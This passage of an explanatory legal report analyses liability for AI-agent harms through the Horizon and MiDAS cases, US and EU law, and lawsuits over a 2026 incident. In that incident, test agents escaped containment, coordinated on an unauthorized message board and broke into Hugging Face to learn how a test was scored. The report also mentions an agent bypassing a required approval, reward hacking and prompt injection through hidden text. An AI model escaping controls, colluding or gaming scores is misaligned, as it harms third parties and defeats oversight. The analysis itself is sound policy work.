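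*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds precedents for legal actors without full personhood, including one in Spain, so the legal side of the idea is less unusual than it sounds. Whether developers can build agents that reliably obey the law is a separate question, and the paper also examines the idea's technical limits. The coding agent that got around the head of engineering's approval is a small example of the difficulty, since it already had a rule to follow.

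### Horizon

No court has yet traced responsibility for a major injury by an AI agent from the victim back to the developer. In each of two similar older disputes, a public body relied on automated records or decisions from a system supplied by an outside company, and thousands of people lost money.

In 1999, the British Post Office, a state-owned company, began introducing Horizon, an accounting system with no AI in it, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made branch accounts look short of money. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, personally liable for these shortfalls, and hundreds of them were prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting.

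Fujitsu controlled Horizon's code, and the Post Office decided what to do with the system's records. Fujitsu's European director, Paul Patterson, told MPs in January 2026 that Horizon had bugs and errors from the start and that remote access to it had never been a secret (Business and Trade Committee, *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2026, transcript). The public inquiry concluded in the first volume of its report that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that ..." when they prosecuted people (Payne, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, 2025). A bug could produce a false shortfall, but a sub-postmaster could be imprisoned for it only if a prosecutor trusted the software over them.

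The sub-postmasters paid first, although they controlled almost nothing. This was close to the rule in the last section that makes the user alone strictly liable, which gives neither company a financial reason to take care. The Post Office's incentive was even worse, because it recovered money from its sub-postmasters for losses that had never happened. Investigating the bugs would have cost it money and ended those payments.

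Under a 2006 agreement with the Post Office, Fujitsu owed a penalty of £100 to £150 for each faulty transaction, according to The Independent's *Post Office and Fujitsu had deal 19 years ago to fix Horizon*. The document dates from four months before the trial of Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster whom the Post Office sued over a shortfall. Victims have since received about £125,000 each on average, so Fujitsu would have had to pay the top penalty more than 800 times to cover one of them. The contract covered faulty records but not the harm they did to sub-postmasters, because neither company expected to pay for that harm.

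The state has paid for nearly all of the redress so far. By 31 July 2026, about £1,666 million had gone to more than 13,300 claimants, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the total passed £1.7 billion in October, with 87 percent of claims settled. By the end of June, running the schemes had cost another £126.1 million in legal fees (*Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*, 2026), or nearly 8 pence for every pound victims had received by then.

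In evidence to MPs in June 2026, officials accepted that it was a mistake to let the Post Office administer redress for its own wrongs, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). The Post Office had expected 300 claimants, but more than 14,000 applied.

Fujitsu accepts a "moral obligation" to contribute to redress but had paid nothing by the summer of 2026. Patterson told the MPs that the company had set nothing aside in its accounts, would not make an interim payment, and would settle on an amount only after the inquiry's final report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had told Computer Weekly that the government should start from an equal split. Byrne used an estimate of £1.8 billion at the hearing, which would make Fujitsu's half £900 million, or about nine months of the worldwide profits he attributed to the group.

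The government also asked for an interim payment. A minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that one would be "a valuable demonstration of intent", but that the decision was for others to make (Westminster Brief, *Fujitsu*, 2026). The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote in July that the remaining five volumes were still some months away because people facing criticism must first have a chance to respond (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). In mid-November, headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* described Fujitsu's contribution as still to come.

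The government has less bargaining power with Fujitsu than the size of the scandal suggests. Since May 2024 it has extended Fujitsu contracts worth about £500 million, some of them for critical national infrastructure. Patterson said the company didn't want to extend the Post Office contract and was doing so because the government had asked. The Post Office had also built its business on software whose code it did not own, which an expert quoted in the BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon* called "madness". A deployer that cannot easily switch to another AI model could have the same weakness when it asks the developer to share a loss.

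### MiDAS

Horizon's software had bugs, but Michigan's Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) did much of its damage by applying the rules its designers had given it. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing it with private contractors in 2011 and wanted it to decide as much of each claim as possible without staff. It used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions with a set result for each answer. Failing to return a questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

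The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of these fraud findings, and 93 percent involved no fraud, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), published by Justia. Most people learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed. The law then required them to repay their benefits with a penalty of four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

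Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits for about six months after leaving a job. In December 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency told him that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June. It withdrew the finding in September and returned what it had taken, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), but this did not compensate him for the months without the money.

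People who had lost money sued everyone in the chain, and the claims ended differently.

In *Cahoo*, claimants used section 1983 to sue agency officials for taking their property without a fair hearing. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the officials' request to dismiss that claim for qualified immunity, because the right to a hearing beforehand was clearly established. In June 2023, six years into the case, a divided panel of the same court sharply criticized MiDAS but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

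In *Bauserman*, the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution if no other adequate remedy exists. The state can be vicariously liable for its agents whether or not they were following a policy, whereas *Monell* rules out vicarious liability in federal suits against cities. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an existing test for when courts can award damages, and thought this case failed it. The ruling made it possible for about 40,000 workers to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022.

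The *Cahoo* claimants also sued two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, which had played key roles in building and introducing MiDAS. According to an opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the contractors replied that MiDAS had not decided the claimants' cases entirely on its own, and that the injuries were not traceable to the contractors. The judge let the case continue, which allowed the claimants to try to prove the contractors' responsibility but did not award them any money.

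The contractors' defence has some merit, because the agency wanted automatic decisions, and a supplier that builds what its customer ordered has a better excuse than one whose product malfunctions. But a contractor that helps write a rule treating an unanswered letter as fraud can see the danger too.

### What carries over to AI agents

In both disputes, the people with the least control paid first because the public body could take their money before anyone had tested the software. Private deployers often have similar power. A platform can withhold a seller's earnings, and a bank can freeze an account, because an agent has flagged fraud. The victim then has to win the money back, usually without access to the logs. A liability rule for AI agents has to address this problem, for instance by requiring the deployer to show that the agent's finding was reliable before keeping the money.

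Horizon also suggests that the terms for recovering money from a supplier should be firmly set before an accident. The state paid the victims, as it should have, but then had to wait for the supplier to contribute voluntarily. Delay alone weakens deterrence, because a company that discounts future costs by 10 percent a year would treat a £10 million bill due in twenty years as a cost of about £1.5 million today.

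Governments' limits on recourse fit AI companies poorly. Germany's requirement of intent or gross negligence makes sense where recourse for an ordinary mistake could ruin a public employee. The same leniency may suit the bookkeeping firm's employee, but not a model developer, which can insure itself, raise its prices and correct the fault for every customer.

The evidence on police budgets is more useful, because it suggests that a central fund should not absorb every loss. The study of military doctors applies more narrowly, because the doctors apparently responded to the prospect of an investigation or a mark on their records. That prospect might also influence engineers and managers at an AI company, but it would not influence the agent.

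The Horizon and MiDAS cases don't show what happens when a system's behaviour comes from training. Engineers could look for Horizon's bugs in its code, and a court could read the MiDAS rules. If a bookkeeping agent accepts a forged invoice, there may be no line of code or written rule that caused it to. The developer can blame the setup chosen by the firm using the agent, the firm can blame the model, and both will have a better chance of avoiding payment than Fujitsu or Michigan's contractors had.

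## Who is liable for an AI agent's harm under current United States law?

No US federal statute settles who pays when an AI agent harms someone. Victims have to use general state tort law, consumer protection statutes and a 1986 federal hacking law. Their prospects depend heavily on the kind of loss. Someone with a physical injury may have several good claims, while a client whose money the agent sent to the wrong account has few.

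### Negligence

Lawyers expect foreseeability to be a central question in negligence claims over AI agents, according to *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), which summarizes an article in The New York Times. A company that knew of a danger and did nothing is exposed to liability, but a victim may struggle to prove negligence if the developer did not expect the agent's behaviour.

A kind of accident becomes more foreseeable once it has happened. In early 2025 a company could plausibly have said that nobody expected its agent to break into another business's computers while working on an unrelated task. After the incidents of July 2026, few could say so. The first victims of a new kind of accident therefore tend to have the weakest claims, and publicity about their cases helps later victims.

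Foreseeability also depends on what a company knows privately, so a developer that finds near misses in its agents' logs creates evidence against itself. This discourages monitoring, a version of the problem that Arlen and Kraakman described. Negligence law partly corrects for this by also holding a company liable for dangers it should have discovered with reasonable care, but the victim then has to prove what a proper review would have found.

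Negligence law also usually denies compensation for purely financial loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak in the Los Angeles area could not recover their lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone in the businesses or damaged their property. Courts make exceptions, mainly where the defendant had a special relationship with the victim. The bookkeeping client might qualify for an exception if it sued the firm that handles its money, but probably not if it sued a model developer that had never heard of it.

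### Product liability

To sue over a defective AI agent, a victim has to persuade the court that software is a product. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law. Its 1998 summary defines products mainly as tangible goods and includes other things only when people distribute and use them similarly.

Courts have also distinguished a product from the ideas it contains. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the information in it, and suggested that it might cover software that fails to work as designed.

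*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the same issue for AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

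An agent usually does harm through its actions, so this reasoning should suit agents better than chatbots. A bookkeeping agent that obeys text hidden in an invoice has failed at its job, whatever ideas the text expressed. But Conway's decision does not bind other courts, and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury or an appeals court.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, the language model behind the app. Under the usual American rule, a component's maker is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and that integration made the product defective. A developer that helped a customer design a payment agent could be liable on either ground. A developer that sold the same model to thousands of businesses on standard terms would be liable only if the model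 itself was defective, which is harder to show for a model with so many uses.

Many states also require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For an AI model, the victim may need expert evidence about training that only the developer has seen. California is more generous to victims. Under a 1978 decision, once the victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

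People harmed by a defective product can sue even if they did not buy it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a case in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT worsened a user's delusions and helped him plan violence. She says she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report serious but did not restrict his account. Her claims include negligence, design defect and failure to warn. If she did report him, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

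Even with clear proof of a defect, the bookkeeping client would probably lose a claim against the developer, because the loss is purely financial.

### Agency law

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because agency law concerns persons who act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and a malfunctioning program has the same legal consequences as any other malfunctioning instrument. The bookkeeping firm is therefore in roughly the position of a business with a faulty machine, and a victim has to show a defect in the program or some fault in how the firm used it.

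Contract law is stricter with deployers. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can commit a business to a contract even if no employee reviewed the deal. This protects people who make deals with an AI agent, but not someone who made no deal with it, like the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list.

A company that supplies AI can be a legal agent of the business that uses it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and got none of them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, held that Workday could count as an agent because employers had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to it.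 She warned that treating software decisions differently from human ones could severely weaken discrimination law. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age claim. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated.

*Mobley* lets victims sue the supplier as well as the deployer, but the ruling depended largely on the wording of the discrimination statutes. The bookkeeping client would gain little by arguing that the model developer was the firm's agent. The developer would still owe nothing unless it had committed a wrong of its own, and a business is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness.

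### Speech and Section 230

In chatbot cases, AI companies have argued that the First Amendment protects their models' output as speech. Judge Conway was not prepared to accept this argument at an early stage of *Garcia*. Companies have also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability as publishers of information that someone else provided.

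정 reports that it is unclear how these defences apply when an AI system acts on other computers. They look weak here. A human hacker also works by typing text, but that doesn't make a break-in protected speech. Section 230 protects a service that hosts other people's words, whereas an agent that sends a payment has produced the instruction itself. The defences may be stronger if the harm comes from a message, such as a false accusation that an agent copied from a website and emailed to someone's employer.

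### What California's AB 316 changes

California enacted AB 316 in October 2025 after a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

The bill did not change the basis of liability, according to *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It only removed a theoretical defence that no one appeared to have used in California and that would probably have failed, as it did when Air Canada tried it in Canada. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The committee's reading seems right, because the victim must still prove negligence, a defect or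 whatever else the claim requires.

The Act lets the defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity", according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*. In the bookkeeping case, the firm could not defend itself by arguing that the agent chose the account on its own. But it could argue that the client would have lost the money even with an approval step, that the developer was mostly to blame, or that no reasonable bookkeeper would have expected the error.

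The argument about what a bookkeeper would have expected is very close to the one the Act forbids. A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but may be able to argue that nobody could have predicted what it did. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments. An analysis by the Assembly's Judiciary Committee treated the bill as a way to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The final text expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability, so the Act may do less than the committee expected.

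California's Act may have a clearer effect on how juries divide blame. Some of the mock jurors described earlier put part of the blame on the AI system, which cannot pay. The Act mentions only the fault of other persons and entities, and an AI system is probably neither. A judge could therefore tell jurors to divide all the fault among the people and companies involved.

AB 316 applies to developers, deployers and users, but does not specify which of them is liable. Under other California law, defendants who are at fault are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Someone with $1 million in medical bills could collect the full amount from a developer that was 10 percent to blame if the deployer had no money.

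### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models when agents running on them escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

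METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face had described the intrusion as an attempt to obtain the answers.

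The agents' motive cannot make OpenAI guilty, because American law does not treat an AI system as having intentions that it could attribute to a company. But the motive is relevant to whether the harm was foreseeable, because AI systems that pursue a score in unintended ways are a well-known problem. A year earlier, the California committee's analysis of AB 316 had described a system that won points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing instead of finishing the race.

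Hugging Face was the main victim and had to investigate the intrusion and secure its systems. The agents also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so the owners of that data might have claims too. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user. It had trained the models, built the test environment, decided which safeguards to remove, and set the task. Because OpenAI could have taken nearly every precaution on the attacking side, a court would not need to divide responsibility along a supply chain. The case can therefore show whether existing law makes a company pay for harm done by its own agents, but it will give little guidance on how to split a loss between a developer and a bookkeeping firm. OpenAI might still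 try to shift some blame to the maker of outside software used in the test environment, or to Hugging Face for its security, and AB 316 would allow it to.

OpenAI accepts that its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them, and that it had reduced their safeguards for the test. Reducing the safeguards was not necessarily careless, because a developer can't find out how dangerous a model could be if safeguards restrict what it does in the test. Whether OpenAI was negligent depends more on how well it contained and monitored the agents.

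On that point, the plaintiffs allege much more than OpenAI has accepted. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports the allegations of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that has sued the company. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. It draws much of its account from OpenAI's own technical report and METR's investigation. If that account is accurate, it's strong evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen a break-in somewhere.

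The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Either might be enough for negligence, but the outcome under hacking law could depend on whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them.

### The intent gap in hacking law

An OpenAI employee who deliberately did what the agents did would almost certainly have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Among other things, the Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization to obtain information. People who suffer damage or loss from a violation can also sue, but usually only if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. These losses include the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring systems, a kind of financial loss that negligence law may not cover.

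However, nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest using a provision that covers recklessness. They argue that running a highly capable model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could count as reckless. But the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the access itself must still be intentional.

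The two precedents they cite are limited because both involve deliberate acts, whereas OpenAI says it was trying to contain its agents. Robert Morris was convicted after a program he released in 1988 copied itself across university and military computers and caused far more damage than he had planned. The appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended the damage, but he had designed the program to enter computers he had no right to use. In a 2021 case, a Porsche owner alleged that a software update from the carmaker had damaged the car. Porsche had not meant to cause damage, but it had sent the update on purpose.

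A plaintiff might instead allege **willful blindness**, which lets a court treat a defendant as knowing something it deliberately avoided learning. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed the fact was very likely true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. A company that failed to read its security alerts would probably not meet this test, but one whose managers told staff to stop reading them might.

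The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) divides future cases by what the human intended. If a user tells an agent to hack a rival, the agent is the user's tool and the usual rules apply. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, courts may ask whether a break-in was foreseeable. If nobody anticipated the behaviour, intent is very hard to prove, though ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could change that. The break-in at Hugging Face has features of the last two situations.

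Anthropic's incidents would be harder to prosecute. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. It blamed a configuration error that left the test environments connected to the internet, though the models had been told they had no internet access. Cohen and colleagues also report that two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions. A victim who doesn't know about a break-in cannot sue, so in cases like these any liability rule depends on the developer disclosing what happened.

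Intent is easier to establish when a company continues after an objection. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon had told Perplexity to stop its AI-powered browser from shopping on Amazon's site for customers who had supplied their passwords. Amazon sued Perplexity, not the customers. A federal court granted a preliminary injunction because Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims, even though the customers had consented. The injunction was on hold during an appeal as of July 2026, according to Alston & Bird.

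California's hacking statute may be easier to use than the federal one. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. This might include a company that did not plan a break-in but knew its agents were getting into outside systems and let them continue. A company that should have known but didn't would still not be liable under it.

Hugging Face could therefore have no claim under either negligence or hacking law for the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion. Negligence does not require intent but may exclude that cost, and hacking law covers it only if there was intent or knowledge. The table compares Hugging Face's position with that of the bookkeeping client.

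| Route | Hugging Face against OpenAI | The bookkeeping client against the model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Strong on foreseeability if the alleged warnings are true, but a court may exclude purely financial loss | Weak, because the loss is purely financial and the parties are strangers |
| Product liability | Awkward, because OpenAI was testing the models and had not sold them | Weak, because the loss is purely financial |
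| Agency law | Adds little, because OpenAI was using its own tools | Adds little without a statute that covers agents |
| Hacking law | Covers the cost of responding, but requires intent or knowledge | Does not apply if the agent used access the firm had given it |

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. The order cannot change what prosecutors must prove. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

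### The lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Two lawsuits concern the break-in directly. Florida had sued OpenAI before it happened, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI companies. None of these actions seeks damages for Hugging Face, and none has gone to trial.

| Action | Legal theory | What it could lead to | Latest reported step |
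|---|---|---|---|
| LASST v. OpenAI | Unfair competition, based largely on California's hacking statute | A court order and lawyers' fees, but no damages | Complaint filed on 29 September 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court orders, civil penalties, restitution and surrender of profits | Complaint filed on 16 November 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Court orders, including a temporary halt to new models | Request for the halt filed on 28 September 2026 |
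| FTC inquiry | Possible unfair or deceptive practices | An enforcement case, which could lead to orders or penalties | Subpoenas reported on 15 October 2026 |

LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said Hugging Face had not sued for "structural reasons", which he did not explain. Under California's hacking statute, only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can claim damages. LASST therefore used the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to rely on violations of other laws, but only if the plaintiff has itself lost money or property.

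LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident, which may be enough to let it sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because it had diverted staff time to fighting the insurer's policy. Time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

Proving knowledge will be harder. LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. But AB 316 only removes a defence, so LASST would still have to show what people at OpenAI knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

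LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. The law already forbids this, so the order would mainly let a judge punish a further violation as contempt of court. The suit might do more by forcing OpenAI to disclose internal documents.

California has an easier case because its attorney general does not need to show a personal loss. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it contained and monitored its models, and that its testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. According to Xinhua, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state could show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading without proving that the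 company intended the break-in.

According to Boone, an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That argument may help OpenAI's reputation more than its legal defence, because a court could more easily find the break-in foreseeable if every laboratory knew that agents can ignore their instructions.

The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a million misled users the same way, the penalty would be $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted violations in ways that lead to large penalties. In 2022 an appeals court approved about $302 million in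 penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

Public nuisance is the less certain theory. California courts accepted it against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in 2021 in a case against an opioid maker, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. That objection is weak against OpenAI because it was running the agents itself.

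The attorney general also says OpenAI has given investigators little beyond public information and redacted messages. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

**Florida.** The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is dated 1 June, the month before the break-in, and mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users and the people around them. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings, and gave instructions to children considering suicide.

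Florida also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies often indemnify their executives, much as cities indemnify police officers. But Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, generally allows this only for executives who acted in good faith, so a finding of willful misconduct might leave Altman to pay some of the cost himself.

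*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. A halt to new models would cost OpenAI far more than the penalties for 80 incidents. It would also be poorly targeted at the harms Florida describes, because it would not necessarily make the existing chatbot safer.

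The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). It is looking into possible unfair or deceptive practices (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). Two weeks later, Washenko reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026). The agency has not announced any finding of wrongdoing.

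Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This resembles the economic test for negligence, except that the FTC can act before anyone is hurt and does not have to prove intent. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the company broke a specific rule or an earlier order, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the agency's main ways of recovering money for consumers. A first case against an AI company might therefore end in an order to improve its safeguards, with fines only if the company later disobeyed the order.

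## How do the European Union and other countries assign liability for AI agents?

The European Union has established by statute that software is a product, while American courts still argue about whether it is one. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes software companies liable for certain harms without proof of carelessness. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date.

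The bookkeeping client would get nothing under the new directive, because it does not cover lost money. To see how it works, suppose a tenant lets an AI agent run the heating in a flat. An Italian company built the agent on an American developer's model and sells it under its own brand. During a hard frost, the agent switches the heating off to save money. A pipe bursts, and the water ruins €20,000 worth of furniture in the neighbour's flat.

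### Who counts as the manufacturer

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's own computer or in the cloud. It doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't cover the contents of an e-book.

The Italian company is a manufacturer because it developed the agent, but it would also be one if it had only put its brand on an agent somebody else built. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own name is liable without fault for the harm the agent does to people. A business that resells another company's agent under its own brand therefore takes on liability for work it may not be able to inspect.

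The American developer is probably the manufacturer of a component, since a component can be intangible. It is liable if its model was defective and made the agent defective. It avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or the Italian company's instructions. The Italian company has no equivalent defence, because a manufacturer is also liable for the defective components it builds in. The neighbour can therefore win against the Italian company without knowing whether the model or the software around it failed. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU, if it has one.

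The directive does not list companies that only use an agent among the liable parties, so the bookkeeping firm would not be liable under it if it bought a finished agent, however carelessly it set the permissions. The firm could become a manufacturer by building its own agent on a developer's model, or by making a **substantial modification** to one it bought. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

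Connecting a report-writing agent to a bank account might meet both conditions, but switching on a payment feature that came with the agent would not. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to list few foreseen uses, so that anything unusual counts as the customer's modification. A short list protects them only partly, because a court also considers reasonably foreseeable use when it decides whether the original product was defective.

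The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company, not the original author, is liable for the software's defects. A business that builds an agent on a model that a university gives away could therefore be the only party the victim can sue.

### Defects that appear after the sale

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so the Italian company could not avoid liability by warning customers that its agent sometimes behaves unexpectedly. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

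A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. This defence is mostly unavailable to a company that can still send updates, because the directive treats the product as remaining within its control. The company is liable for an update that makes the agent worse, and for failing to supply one needed for safety. Suppose researchers publish a new way to hide commands in web pages and the company takes months to respond. If an attacker uses the method before then, the attacker's role does not reduce what the company owes the victim. But the company may avoid liability if it supplied a fix and the customer never installed it.

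A major update can also count as a new product. An agent first sold in November 2026 falls under the old rules, but a substantial retraining in 2027 would bring it under the new ones. The retraining would also restart the ten-year period after which claims generally expire.

The most important remaining defence covers **development risks**. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. Prompt injection is too well known to qualify. The defence is harder to apply when everyone knew that models sometimes behave strangely but nobody could have found the particular fault. If that general knowledge is enough to defeat the defence, AI companies will rarely be able to use it, but otherwise many of the accidents that people worry about most could go uncompensated.

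Member states can also drop this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Someone harmed by an undiscoverable fault could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

### Proving the case

The neighbour must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, and at first has little evidence beyond the wet furniture. Once the neighbour shows enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the company may have to compile new documents and present them in a form people can understand. Reed Smith regard this as a significant change in countries where each side in a lawsuit usually sees little of the other's evidence.

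The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it owes;
- the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Switching off the heating in a hard frost might be an obvious malfunction. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

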